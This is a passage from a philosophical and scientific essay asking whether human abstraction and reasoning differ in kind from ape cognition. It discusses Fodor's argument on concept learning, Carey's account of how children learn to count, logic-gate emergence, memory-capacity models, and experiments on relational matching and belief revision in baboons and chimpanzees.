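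Ward's own account of catching a ball makes this less convincing. Outfielders reach a ball by running so that it seems to move through their field of view at a steady rate, not by calculating where it will land. In 2004 Dennis Shaffer and colleagues attached small cameras to dogs and found that the dogs chase frisbees in much the same way. Most outfielders don't know they use this method, so they could not give it as their reason for running as they do. A player can say why he wanted to catch the ball, but this part of his skill seems to be the same as a dog's.

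### Does reason spread too far?

Hegarty (2025), in *Transformative Rationality and the Problem of ‘Creeping Rationalism’*, worries that the view makes too many capacities rational. Some of its defenders count a capacity as rational if it makes sense to ask "Why?" about some exercises of it. One can ask a man why he is walking, or why he is holding his breath, so walking and breathing would count. These philosophers also believe that natural science cannot completely explain rational capacities, because it does not deal with relations of justification. They would have to conclude that physiology cannot completely explain breathing. Hegarty considers several ways to narrow the criterion, and argues that the promising ones are either circular or inconsistent with the core of the view.

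McLear describes a more moderate view that avoids this result. Reason might change how people exercise a capacity, and the results of exercising it, without changing the capacity itself. A crystal glass in bubble wrap is as fragile as before, but a knock no longer shatters it. Similarly, a diver has ordinary lungs, whose workings physiology can explain, but her reasons help determine when she takes a breath.

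McLear attributes this view to Kant, and thinks that reason affects perception by controlling attention. The girl at the pond might look again at the stick because she doubts her first impression, and notice that it seems to straighten as she lifts it out. An ape with the same eyesight might never look for that. McLear adds that Kant often described reason as conflicting with our animal side, which would be strange if reason had transformed every human desire. This conflict is weaker evidence, because people's reasons can conflict with each other too.

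The moderate view fits the evidence from vision better than Boyle's does. It also partly restores the first half of premise 4, since apes and humans could have the same capacity to see. But an ape that does badly in a test might have attended to the wrong things, so experimenters could not assume that it had used its eyes as a child would.

### Reason and embodied cognition

Transformative theorists still have to explain how the change comes about. Ward looks for an answer in *embodied cognition*, a movement whose researchers explain mental abilities by how a body interacts with its surroundings and assume as little internal calculation as possible. A favourite example is how outfielders catch balls. These researchers usually start with simple skills, sometimes taking ideas from Rodney Brooks's insect-like robots, and then try to work up to planning and mathematics. Ward thinks that starting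 this way tempts them to treat reason as something added on top of the simpler skills.

Ward recommends starting from culture instead. Giving and asking for reasons is a social practice that children learn by growing up among people who do it. On his account, learning it changes what they can do with their perceptions, because they come to see things that they can name, argue about and use to support a claim. He takes Heyes's theory of cognitive gadgets as a template, so his account can begin with simple capacities and still end with a transformed mind.

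Ward also considers a third view, which he calls deflationism and thinks Shaun Gallagher may accept. On this view, reason is only a large collection of skills of the same general kind that animals have. Deflationists do not have to explain how perceptions become reasons, because they deny that reasons involve anything of a different kind. Ward objects that they cannot distinguish a mathematician responding to an unfinished proof from a moth responding to a light bulb. They could answer that the mathematician can check her steps, and check her way of checking, which no moth can do. Ward would call that a difference in kind. It may be one, but by Adler's standard it would still be superficial if it appeared once a mind had enough of these skills.

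Ward's proposal is a research programme. The best evidence that culture can change perception comes from reading. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned the brains of adults who had learned to read as children, as adults or not at all. In readers, parts of the visual cortex responded more strongly to print and to some checkerboard patterns, and many of these changes also appeared in people who had learned as adults. Nobody has yet done a comparable experiment on learning to give reasons.

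## Whether old parts or more capacity can produce a new kind of thought

Learning to read gives part of the visual cortex a new use without adding a new organ. If premise 2 of the argument from apes is true, changes like this could never lead to abstraction, because combining old capacities only produces more elaborate responses of the same sort. One defense of the premise, that a whole can only do what its parts do, fails because four electronic switches connected together can do something none of them can do alone.

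A NAND gate has two inputs and one output, each of which is on (1) or off (0). The output is off when both inputs are on, and on in all other cases. An exclusive-or circuit turns on when exactly one of its two inputs is on, so it detects whether they differ. No single NAND gate does this, but four of them do if an engineer connects them as follows:

1. Gate 1 receives both inputs, A and B.
2. Gate 2 receives A and the output of gate 1.
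3. Gate 3 receives B and the output of gate 1.
4. Gate 4 receives the outputs of gates 2 and 3, and its own output is the answer.

| A | B | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 | Gate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose A is on and B is off. Gate 1 is on because its inputs are not both on. Gate 2 therefore has both inputs on and turns off, while gate 3 stays on because B is off. Gate 4 has only one input on, so it turns on. If B also comes on, gate 1 turns off, which turns gate 2 on and keeps gate 3 on. Gate 4 then has both inputs on, so it turns off.

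Three of these circuits can do a miniature version of relational matching. One compares the two items in the first pair, another does the same for the second pair, and the third compares their outputs. The third circuit's output is off whenever both pairs show the same relation, even if the pairs have no item in common, as with 0, 0 and 1, 1. This is weak emergence, since anyone who knows the gates and the wiring can work out what the whole will do.

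What the engineer can build depends on the parts, though. An AND gate turns on when both its inputs are on, and an OR gate when at least one is. No number of these gates can produce exclusive-or, because switching on an input to a circuit made only of them can never switch its output off. So some claims of the same form as premise 2 are true, and a defender of the premise might hope that simple capacities are like AND and OR gates. But neurons can inhibit as well as excite each other, and Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that networks of idealised neurons with both kinds of connection can compute any logical function.

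The defender can still say that exclusive-or is just another response to signals that are present. Rats and pigeons in the experiment by Maes and colleagues learned an exclusive-or rule, that each of two signals brought a reward but the pair did not. They did not apply the rule to new signals. The matching circuit is limited in the same way because it compares only the signals on its own wires, while a child who can match shapes can go on to match sounds. An engineer also had to work out the circuit's wiring. In a mind, evolution or learning would have to do that, and the American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning could not do it.

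### Fodor's argument

Fodor published several versions of the argument between 1975 and 2008, which Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, compare and criticise. They illustrate it with a common type of experiment. People see objects of various shapes, sizes and colours, the experimenter tells them which ones are "daxes", and they have to work out what a dax is. Suppose it is anything small or red. Fodor would then reason roughly like this:

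1. To learn what a dax is, people have to think of possible answers and test them against the examples.
2. They can think of the right answer only if they already have the concepts *small*, *red* and *or*.
3. If they have these concepts, they could already think of something as small or red. They have only learned which of the thoughts open to them goes with the word "dax".
4. If daxes were instead something that nobody could describe in terms of concepts they already had, people could not think of the right answer and so could not test it.
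5. Therefore learning never enables people to think anything that they could not have thought before.

Fodor added that hardly any everyday concept has a definition. Carey (2011), in *Precis of the origin of concepts*, agrees that nobody can express the meanings of words such as "cause", "seven" or "dog" in terms of perceptual features. If these concepts are not combinations of simpler ones, then by step 4 people must have been born with them, a conclusion Fodor accepted even for "carburettor".

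Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had replied to Locke in a similar way in his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, finished in about 1704 and published in 1765. He added "except the intellect itself" to the old saying that there is nothing in the intellect that was not first in the senses. He thought that the mind finds ideas such as unity, substance and cause in its own nature. He compared the mind to a block of marble whose veins already trace the figure of Hercules, so that a sculptor has only to uncover it, whereas Condillac's marble statue has no such veins. Leibniz and Fodor both argue from what learning requires. *Innate Ideas, Nativism* distinguishes this approach from Noam Chomsky's better-known argument that children hear too little speech to work out grammar from it.

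If Fodor is right, neither apes nor humans can learn to abstract, so evolution must have supplied the concepts humans have. Allen and Bickhard (2013), in *Stepping off the pendulum*, point out that evolution would then have produced representations in creatures whose ancestors had none, and they see no reason why learning could not do the same. In a 1975 debate with Piaget and Chomsky, Fodor himself said he was "inclined to think that the argument has to be wrong".

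Step 1 is wrong as a claim about all learning. The indigo bunting, a North American songbird, migrates at night and steers by the stars. *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (Carey, 2014) describes how a nestling watches the sky turn and stores the pattern of stars around the point that stays still, which marks north. When researchers made a planetarium sky turn around a different point, the birds later treated that point as north. A bunting learns this without considering alternatives. Rule and Piantadosi reply that the bird may only be filling in a detail of a representation it was born with. That seems right, so the bunting shows that an animal can learn without testing hypotheses, but not that it can learn a new kind of thought.

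The same researchers have a better answer of their own, based on the fact that real minds have limited memories. A mind that can join no more than five symbols at a time cannot form a thought that takes six. But if it learns to treat three of the symbols as a unit with its own name, and does the same with the other three, it can form the whole thought from the two names. Learning has then let it think something it could not think before. Fodor recognised this in 1975 but considered it irrelevant, because he was discussing an ideal mind with unlimited memory.

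Rule and Piantadosi answer that if the mind's basic operations are *Turing-universal* and concepts are computations, an ideal mind could already express every concept, and neither learning nor evolution could add another. A system is Turing-universal if, given unlimited time and memory, it can carry out every computation that any computer can. Some very simple systems are universal. Rule 110, for example, is a row of black and white squares with eight rules for recolouring each square according to its own colour and its neighbours'. Likewise, no program written in Python lets Python compute something it could not compute before, but programmers still write new programs.

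The weakest part of this answer is the claim that human minds are universal. The main evidence is that people can learn to use universal systems such as programming languages, but they need years of teaching first and usually something to write on. Nobody has similar evidence about apes. Still, if a row of black and white squares can be universal, an ape's brain might be too. Apes would then have all the basic operations and lack only the memory or training to do more with them.

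### How children learn to count

The psychologist Susan Carey goes further and argues that learning can create concepts that nobody could define in terms of the learner's earlier ones. Her main example is counting, which she thinks children learn by *Quinean bootstrapping*, a process she named after the philosopher W. V. Quine. On Carey's account, a toddler begins with three ways of representing quantity. She has a sense of approximate number, as rats and pigeons do, which can distinguish 10 dots from 20 but not from 11. She can keep track of up to three individual things. She also understands some of the grammar of quantity, such as "a", "some" and plural endings. None of these can represent exactly seven. She gets there in stages:

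1. Shortly after her second birthday, she learns to recite "one, two, three, four" while touching one thing after another. The words mean no more to her than "a, b, c, d".
2. She works out what "one" means, but takes all the other number words to mean something like "some". About seven to nine months later she works out "two", then "three", and then "four". For each word, she remembers a sample set and uses the word for any set that she can pair off with it, one thing to one thing.
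3. She notices that when she counts three things, she finishes on the word that she already uses for three things.
4. She matches the order of the words to the order of the sets, so that the next word goes with a set that has one more thing in it.
5. At about three and a half, she extends this pattern to the rest of the words she can recite. "Seven" now means exactly seven.

After that, she still needs about six months to connect the words with her sense of approximate number, and she realises only later that there is no highest number.

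Carey's evidence for the stages is that children perform consistently across very different tasks. A child who understands only "one" and "two" in one task understands only those two in the others. Carey thinks much of the process involves no hypothesis testing. Memorising the list of number words involves none, and simple association may be enough to connect the "three" in that list with the "three" the child uses for sets.

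In 2012 Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman presented a rival account, a computer model that does learn by testing hypotheses. It has 15 built-in operations, including logical ones, and concepts for sets of one, two, three and four. It combines these into more than 11,000 possible rules and compares them with examples of number words that parents use. The rule it ends up with is recursive. If a set has one member, the model answers "one". Otherwise, it removes one member, finds the word for what remains, and gives the next word in the list. The model goes through much the same stages as children. Carey objects that nobody has shown that toddlers have the logical operations it needs. She also thinks the search would become hopeless if the model had to choose among all the concepts a child has rather than just 15 useful ones.

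In the model, children learn exact numbers by combining parts they already have, although some of those parts are logical operations and not simple capacities. In Carey's account, children make a new concept by memorising, pairing and comparing. Her account, if correct, would weaken Premise 2 more, because those abilities are closer to what many animals have.

### Does bootstrapping assume what it should explain?

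Rey (2014), in *Innate and Learned*, argues that a child could not bootstrap a concept unless her mind could already express it. To see that the list of number words is like the series of sets, she has to understand both as sequences in which each step adds one. But the few examples she has seen also fit endless other patterns. Rey borrows a puzzle from Nelson Goodman, who called something "grue" if, roughly, it is green until a certain date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined before that date is equally good evidence that emeralds are grue and that they are green. Similarly, a child's experience of small sets doesn't rule out that "five" means any number above four. Rey concludes that the child can pick out the right pattern only if she can already think of it.

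Rey accepts that bootstrapping may explain how children come to *use* a concept. He thinks it increases what he calls their functioning psychological expressive power, but not the range of things their minds could in principle express. On this view, concepts can be both innate and learned. Carey finds this notion of innateness empty, because everyone agrees that people had the potential to acquire any concept they ever use.

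She also replies that the child does not need the general idea of adding one. The child only needs to see that a set of three has one more thing than a set of two, which she can do with sets this small. The stranger patterns never occur to the child, so she does not have to reject them. The two sequences she is comparing, and the few things she does with number words, leave her few ways to go wrong.

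Two animal studies support this reply. Alex, an African grey parrot that Irene Pepperberg trained for some 30 years, could say how many things there were in sets of up to six. He had also learned the same six words as names for printed numerals, although nobody had ever shown him numerals together with sets. Pepperberg then taught him names for the numerals 7 and 8, and that 6 is smaller than 7 and 7 is smaller than 8. In 2012 she and Carey reported that he answered correctly the first time someone showed him seven treats and asked how many there were. He also picked out sets of a particular size correctly 11 times out of 12. His lessons had left open whether 7 meant any number above six, but he took it to mean one more than six.

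In the other study, from 2009, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues taught four young macaques that they got more to drink when they chose the larger number of dots. Separately, the monkeys learned that they also got more when they chose the later symbol in a list of 21. The first time they had to choose between dots and a symbol, they chose whichever would bring more to drink. They had matched one sequence to the other without being trained to.

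Carey had suspected that only humans could bootstrap, until these results changed her mind. One parrot trained for decades is little evidence of what animals usually do, but it does show that a mind without human language can make the final leap. Rey is right that a learner cannot find a pattern without some grasp of "next" and "more". But if parrots and monkeys have that too, a child's understanding of exact numbers can develop from old capacities, whether or not we say that she gained a new power of expression. The child also needs a list of number words, which other people have to teach her.

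### Starting from action

Allen and Bickhard think that Fodor and Carey both wrongly assume that new representations can only come from older ones. If that were so, neither learning nor evolution could have produced the first representation. Since representations exist, the assumption must be false.

They blame the idea that a mental representation is a kind of code. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S, but only for people who already know what S is. A code therefore always gets its meaning from something else. A representation must also do more than vary with what it stands for. A thermostat detects changes in temperature without knowing that it is detecting temperature.

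Mark Bickhard proposes instead that representation arises from action. A frog that detects a small moving speck gets ready to flick out its tongue, and so anticipates something to eat. If the speck is a pebble, the anticipation is false. On his account, the frog's state is a representation because it can be wrong in this way, and the frog did not need an earlier representation to get into it. A baby's idea of a toy block would similarly consist of many connected anticipations about what she would see and feel if she turned it over, dropped it or put it in her mouth.

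This gives a plausible answer, built from simple capacities, to where the first representations came from. It is much less clear how to get from the frog to the concept of a prime number. Other critics suggested that children might learn about objects without innate concepts. Carey (2011) answered in *Concept Innateness Concept Continuity and Bootstrapping* that they had not specified how anyone could construct representations of objects from sensorimotor ones. Bickhard rejects construction of that kind, but his account needs a similar explanation of each step. To explain reflection, he suggests a second system that interacts with the first as the first interacts with the world. That may well describe reflective judgement, but it does not explain why children would develop such a system and apes would not.

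### How memory limits the rules a learner can find

A child learning to count has to keep a set, a word and a place in the counting list in mind together, so her progress may depend on how much she can hold in memory. Cantlon and Piantadosi use a computer model to show how a little more memory could make a new kind of learning possible.

The model looks for the shortest program that produces a given sequence. For "abbabbabb", it might find

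repeat(pair(a, pair(b, b)), 3)

which pairs two b's, puts an a in front of them and repeats the result three times. Counting each operation, letter and number as one symbol, the program has seven symbols, compared with nine letters in the sequence. It would still have seven if the sequence had 300 letters. When a program is shorter than the sequence, the learner has found a rule, and by changing the last number it can continue the sequence indefinitely. When no shorter program exists, the learner can do no better than memorise.

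In the sequence ABAB, a learner that can hold only three items sees ABA or BAB, and never sees the pair AB occur twice. A learner that can hold four sees the repetition, but the rule for it, repeat(pair(A, B), 2), has five symbols, so it is longer than the sequence. With six items, ABABAB, the rule is shorter. The exact length at which this happens depends on how one counts symbols. Cantlon and Piantadosi examined every possible sequence and found that even a perfect reasoner would generally discover almost no structure unless it could hold more than four or five items.

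The model illustrates well how a difference in degree can lead to a difference in kind, but it makes two assumptions that matter here. One is that the learner has to see the whole pattern at once. An animal that remembers only the last item can still learn that B follows A and A follows B, which is enough to continue ABAB forever. But it would have learned only associations between those letters, so it would not recognise the same pattern in CDCD. With practice, a learner could also store AB as a unit, as in the example of the mind that joins five symbols, and then notice the unit repeating, which would make up for some lack of memory.

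The other assumption is that every learner, whatever the size of its memory, already has operations such as "repeat" and "pair". Penn and colleagues believe that apes lack operations of roughly this kind, which apply to any subject matter. The model shows that apes with small memories would seem to lack these operations even if they had them, but it does not show that apes have them.

### Two theorems about memory

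Cantlon and Piantadosi also appeal to mathematical results on how memory limits what a machine can do. The machine is a *Turing machine*, which reads a string of *n* symbols from one tape and writes on another. Its memory use is the number of squares it needs on the second tape. Some sets of strings, the *regular languages*, require only a fixed amount of memory, however long the strings get. "AB repeated any number of times" is regular, because the machine only has to store which letter should come next. "Some number of As followed by the same number of Bs" is not regular, because the machine has to count the As, and there can be any number of them.

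In 1965 Richard Stearns, Juris Hartmanis and Philip Lewis proved that a machine needs memory that grows at a certain minimum rate before it can recognise anything beyond the regular languages. *Sublogarithmic Space* gives the theorem in this form:

if *s*(*n*) = *o*(log log *n*), then SPACE(*s*) = SPACE(1)

SPACE(*s*) is the set of languages that machines can recognise with memory proportional to *s*(*n*) on strings of length *n*. The letter *o* means that *s*(*n*) becomes negligible compared with log log *n* as the strings get longer. A machine whose memory grows this slowly can recognise only the regular languages, the same ones that machines with fixed memory can recognise.

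The threshold is very low. With logarithms to base 2, log log *n* is 4 for a string of 65,536 symbols and 5 for one of about 4.3 billion. Memory that grows at this rate is still enough to recognise some patterns that are not regular, such as a list of all the binary numbers of a given length in order (for two digits, 00, 01, 10, 11). The machine can check the list by comparing neighbouring numbers one digit at a time, and mainly has to keep track of which digit it has reached.

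The *space hierarchy theorem* extends the point to larger memories. *A Turing Machine Space Hierarchy* describes the basic result that machines with more memory can recognise some languages that machines with less memory cannot. This holds if the smaller amount of memory becomes negligible compared with the larger as inputs get longer, and if a machine can measure out the larger amount for itself. Many other improvements, such as adding a second tape or using a two-dimensional one, do not enable a Turing machine to solve any new problems.

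However, these theorems concern memory that grows with the input, and a brain's memory capacity does not grow with the length of a sentence. Strictly speaking, a brain with a fixed memory, whether human or ape, can recognise only regular languages. People reach the limit quickly. Most readers cannot follow Cantlon and Piantadosi's example, "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which has only two clauses nested inside the main one.

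The human advantage is also too small for the theorems to apply. The human cortex has nearly three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, but tripling a Turing machine's memory does not enlarge the set of languages it can recognise. A bigger alphabet can always make up for a fixed multiple, because each square can then hold several of the old symbols. The hierarchy theorem applies only when the ratio between the two memories grows without limit.

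The sudden jump from complete failure to complete success disappears when memory is fixed. A learner with *m* bits of memory can count up to 2<sup>*m*</sup> − 1 when checking whether a string has as many Bs as As, so each extra bit roughly doubles the number it can handle. The model of sequence learning is better evidence for the capacity theory than the theorems are, because its threshold occurs at four or five items and does not depend on infinitely long inputs.

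The theorems apply more naturally to people who can write. Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and someone who can always get more paper has a memory that grows with the problem. This supports the view that culture builds the higher faculties at least as strongly as the view that bigger brains build them.

### Children's relational capacity

Children provide a more direct test, because they can relate more things at once as they grow. The psychologist Graeme Halford counted how many things a task requires someone to relate at once. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that children can manage one at about a year old, two at about two years, three at about five and four at about eleven. "The sky is blue" involves one thing, and "the dog is bigger than the cat" involves two. Working out that Ann is taller than Cleo, given that Ann is taller than Beth and Beth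 is taller than Cleo, involves three.

Cantlon and Piantadosi count analogies as involving four items, which the scheme predicts children can handle at eleven. But four-year-olds mostly solved Goswami and Brown's analogy about the doghouse, and Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that children begin to represent rules with four items between the ages of three and five. This is probably because a child can solve the analogy in steps. Once she has realised that a bird lives in a nest, she can forget about both and look for where the dog lives. A problem may therefore involve more items than anyone has to keep in mind at once.

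False-belief tests seem to depend on relational capacity too. To predict where Maxi will look for his chocolate, a child has to relate where it is now, where it was, and which of the two places Maxi knows about. In 2003 Glenda Andrews, Halford and colleagues gave children aged three to five false-belief tests and other tasks that required relating three things but had nothing to do with minds. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, relational capacity accounted for 80 per cent of the age-related variance in the false-belief scores. Most of the improvement with age therefore went along with improvement on the other tasks, though this does not mean that relational capacity explains 80 per cent of all the differences between children.

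It also doesn't show that capacity causes the improvement, because between three and five children also learn more words and have more conversations about what people think. The older signers in Nicaragua are strong evidence that capacity is not enough, since their brains were already adult when new signs for mental states helped some of them understand false beliefs. A child probably has to be able to relate three things before she can understand false beliefs, and then needs other people to talk to her about them.

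The result fits Penn's theory as well as the capacity theory, because the tasks measure how well children relate things, which Penn and colleagues think requires a special system. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show that a measure of plain memory, such as how long a list a child can repeat, predicts success with false beliefs as well as these tasks do.

### Superficial and radical differences

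By Adler's standard, the learners in the sequence model differ only superficially. They differ by degree in how many items they can hold, and those above a certain number can find rules that no learner below it can. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, human abstraction differs in the same way from anything in an ape's mind.

The NAND circuit is harder to classify. Exclusive-or takes at least four gates, so there is a threshold in the number of gates. But two circuits with four identical gates can be wired differently, so that one detects differences between its inputs and the other does not. They differ in arrangement and not in the amount of anything, so this looks like a radical difference by Economos's definition. Yet it involves no strong emergence, because anyone can work out what each circuit does from its wiring.

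Adler's two categories therefore leave out the important possibility that a difference in kind can come from organisation. In Carey's account, the main change when a child grasps counting is that the child connects a list of words with a series of sets. Penn and colleagues also attribute the difference between humans and other animals to organisation.

Premise 2 is true only if no arrangement of simple capacities, in any quantity, could produce the higher faculties. Such claims can sometimes be proved. For example, no circuit made only of AND and OR gates can compute exclusive-or. Adler tried to prove a similar claim about thought, but Economos's reply undermines his argument. Fodor's argument, even if sound, would limit only what a creature can learn in its lifetime, not what can evolve.

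## What experiments show apes can and cannot do

Nobody has proved that simple capacities could never produce the higher faculties, so the argument from apes depends heavily on premise 4, that apes have the simple capacities but lack the three faculties. This is hard to test because an animal can often find the right answer by a simpler route than the experimenter had in mind, and it can also fail despite having the faculty. *Chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) relational matching* describes a game in which chimpanzees had to look for food under the cup whose relative size matched that of a cup in another set. Two of the three animals seemed to fail at first, but they were following a different strategy, which the game did not reward.

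### Matching relations or judging variety

In a same-different test, an animal sees two or more items and gives one response if they are the same and another if they differ. Parrots, dolphins, baboons and pigeons have learned to do this with just two items. In a relational matching test, the animal must also find another display that shows the same relation. Chimpanzees that pass this second test have usually had some training with symbols. But Penn and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Jennifer Vonk in which three orangutans and a gorilla matched pairs without having learned any symbols.

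If relational matching requires abstraction, then at least some apes can abstract. But Penn and colleagues argue that an animal need only judge how varied each display looks. A common measure of variety is *entropy*, which comes from information theory. If a fraction *p*<sub>*i*</sub> of the items in a display are of kind *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

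Identical items have an entropy of 0, however many there are. Two different items have an entropy of 1, and 16 different items have an entropy of 4.

Fagot, Wasserman and Young (2001), in *Discriminating the Relation Between Relations*, trained two baboons and two people to match displays of 16 pictures that were either all alike or all different. The baboons learned the task and could do it with new pictures. They were then tested with a sample of only two pictures, as were the people. This made little difference to the people, or to the baboons when the two pictures were alike, but when the pictures differed, the baboons did no better than chance.

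Entropy explains why baboons did worse with fewer pictures only when the pictures were different. Identical pictures have an entropy of 0 whether there are two or 16, so a baboon that judges variety would notice no change. Sixteen different pictures have an entropy of 4, but two have an entropy of only 1, which is much closer to 0, so the baboon can't easily tell whether they count as varied. An animal that understood difference should find two different pictures as easy as 16. In Wasserman, Fagot and Young's *Same-Different Conceptualization by Baboons (Papio papio)*, entropy also predicted how baboons classified mixtures of same and different items better than several other measures did.

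However, *Generalized Relational Matching by Guinea Baboons (Papio papio) in Two-by-Two-Item Analogy Problems* reports that 6 of 29 baboons learned to match pairs of shapes, and that 5 of those 6 could then match pairs of new shapes. This shows that an entropy of 1 is enough for some baboons to do the task, but not how they do it.

Flemming, Thompson and Fagot (2013), in *Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations*, designed a test to find out. Eight baboons and eight people first learned to match four identical shapes with four identical shapes, and four different shapes with four different shapes. The baboons needed about 400 trials and the people about 35. The researchers then slipped in mixed samples, for which neither choice was correct. They rewarded 80 per cent of these trials at random, so that the animals could not learn which answer to give. An animal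 that went by variety should have chosen whichever display was closer to the sample in entropy:

| Sample | Entropy | Choice predicted by variety | Usual choice of baboons and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAA | 0 | Same | Same |
| AAAB | 0.81 | Mostly same | Different |
| AABB | 1 | No preference | Different |
| AABC | 1.5 | Mostly different | Different |
| ABCD | 2 | Different | Different |

Both species treated a sample as "same" only if all its shapes were identical. They both chose at random when the single odd shape came at the beginning or end of the row.

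This rules out the idea that the baboons simply picked the display closest in variety to the sample, but it does not rule out that they judged variety using a cut-off. All eight had recently learned to match pairs, and a pair of different shapes has an entropy of 1. If that training had taught them to treat anything well above 0 as varied, they would have responded to AABB, and probably to AAAB, just as they did. But an animal that sorts displays into those with no variety and those with some is already close to distinguishing same from different. Flemming and colleagues note that even among people, up to 20 per cent went mainly by variety in a similar task.

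The better objection is that an animal might understand sameness in one task without recognising it in another. Penn and colleagues describe baboons that had learned to judge whether two objects looked the same, and separately to sort objects into food and non-food. The experimenters then asked them to treat two objects as the same if both were food or both were not. The baboons needed an average of 14,576 more trials before they got 80 per cent of new pairs right. A child who understood the word "same" would probably need only a few examples. The baboons did eventually learn the new rule, so their difficulty was in applying a relation they already knew to a new subject.

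### Analogies and models

Penn and colleagues would be more impressed if apes solved analogies in which the two items have different roles. The best evidence that they can comes from Sarah, one of Premack's chimpanzees. In 1981 researchers reported that she could complete analogies between geometric figures and judge that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener.

Twenty years later, further tests showed that Sarah judged the geometric figures by counting how many features changed within each pair. She therefore treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and filling, whereas a person would see two different transformations. Counting changes would not have helped with the padlock and the can, but Sarah had handled such objects for years. When Penn and colleagues reviewed the result in 2008, nobody had repeated it with her or any other animal.

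Researchers have also tested whether chimpanzees can use scale models, as children can by the age of three. Seven chimpanzees watched someone hide a miniature drink can behind one of four small objects in a model, then searched for a real can in the full-sized area. Six did better than chance. A chimpanzee could do this by matching each small object to the large one that looked like it, so the experimenters made all the hiding places look identical. With only position to guide them, just two of the seven succeeded. Even those two might have learned the four positions one by one, because the positions never changed.

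Tests in which animals have to find the corresponding place avoid some of the problems with matching tests. *Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees* recommends them because matching tests require a lot of training and may measure only sensitivity to variety. Apes had only modest success in the search game with three-level boxes, but they had not had thousands of training trials first.

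Premise 4's claim about abstraction is therefore too strong as stated. Some apes and monkeys can match relations, but there is very little evidence that any can use a relation learned in one setting to solve an unfamiliar problem in another.

### Knowing that one might be wrong

Several species can tell when they do not know enough to make a good choice. In some experiments they decline difficult problems and take easier ones instead. If apes have not seen which of two containers holds food, they look inside before choosing. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* distinguishes this ability from thinking about what one already believes, as when a woman who thinks it is sunny sees her dog come in soaking wet, doubts her belief and goes to the window to check.

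In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) let chimpanzees choose between two cups and then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The chimpanzees accepted the offer more often when they had not seen where the food went. They may have been assessing what they knew, or just responding to feeling unsure. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* sets out the first interpretation, which Tomasello favours, and attributes the second to Peter Carruthers and David Williams.

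In another experiment, which comes closer to the example of the woman and her dog, apes and children chose between two boxes that held rewards of different sizes. The experimenter then turned the boxes to show the rewards through other windows, some of which had lenses that made things look larger or smaller. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, apes and five-year-olds tended to peek in from above when the second view conflicted with their first choice, but three-year-olds did not. The apes apparently doubted their first impression and looked again, as the girl at the pond does with the stick.

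### Five experiments on evidence

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, tested whether chimpanzees also take account of how good their evidence is. They worked at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda, with 15 to 23 animals in each of five experiments. In every case a chimpanzee had to work out which box contained food:

1. The experimenter shook one box so that something rattled, and the chimpanzee chose a box. She then turned the other box to show food behind a glass pane, and the chimpanzee could choose again. On other trials she gave the same two clues in the opposite order. The chimpanzees switched much more often when the better clue, seeing the food, came second.
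2. Rattling was now the better clue, and the weaker one was traces of food near a box. Again, the chimpanzees mostly switched when the better clue came second.
3. There were three boxes. The chimpanzees saw food in one, heard a rattle from another and learned nothing about the third. The experimenter then took away the box with the visible food, and most of them chose the one that had rattled.
4. After an animal had chosen the box with the stronger evidence, the experimenter either rattled the other box a second time or dropped another piece of food into it. The chimpanzees were more likely to switch after the new sound than after the repeated one.
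5. The experimenter discredited the first clue. If a rattle had led the chimpanzee to a box, she took out a stone, which could have made the noise. If the chimpanzee had seen an apple through a blurry pane, she showed that the apple was only a picture. The chimpanzees switched more often than in control trials, when she took out a leaf or showed that the pane had no picture on it.

In the first two experiments, the chimpanzees had reason to take their initial choices seriously, according to a description reproduced in Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025). On some trials a chimpanzee got only one clue and one choice, and received whatever was in the box it picked, so it could never be sure of a second chance. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025) reports that rational choices were two to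 three times as common as the alternative throughout. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Krywko for *The evolution of rationality* (2025) that about 18 in 20 chimpanzees followed the expected pattern.

### Can automatic weighting explain the results?

A chimpanzee could pass the first three experiments without thinking about its reasons if it gave each clue a fixed score, such as 3 for seeing food, 2 for a rattle and 1 for crumbs, and went to the box with the highest total. A rattle was the weaker clue in one of the first two experiments and the stronger in the other, and fixed scores would produce that result because 2 is less than 3 and more than 1. The researchers, however, infer from it that chimpanzees weigh clues against each other instead of giving each a fixed value. Engelmann told Krywko that many other animals would probably pass these two tests.

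The fourth experiment is harder to explain this way, because a second rattle should add another 2 points. But chimpanzees may pay less attention to a noise they have just heard, as most animals do. The new sound also meant there was a second piece of food in the box, which would make that box a better choice even for an animal that ignored the quality of evidence.

Fixed scores do not explain the fifth experiment. The stone and the leaf that came out of the box were both inedible, so if each had only lowered the box's score, the chimpanzees should have switched equally often after either one. They responded differently, and to do so they had to connect the stone with the noise they had heard earlier. In Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*, Cathal O'Madagain, a cognitive scientist who did not take part, says that this experiment shows a kind of rationality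 that the first two do not.

Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025) argue in *Nonverbal Rationality?* that responding to discredited evidence requires a basic form of reflection. A man who believes there are apples in a cupboard because he saw them there can drop the belief when he opens the door and sees none, without thinking about why he held it. But if he learns that somebody drugged his coffee before he saw the apples, he has no new evidence about the cupboard, only a reason to distrust what he saw. On their account, he can respond to this only by identifying his evidence as evidence and judging that it may be misleading.

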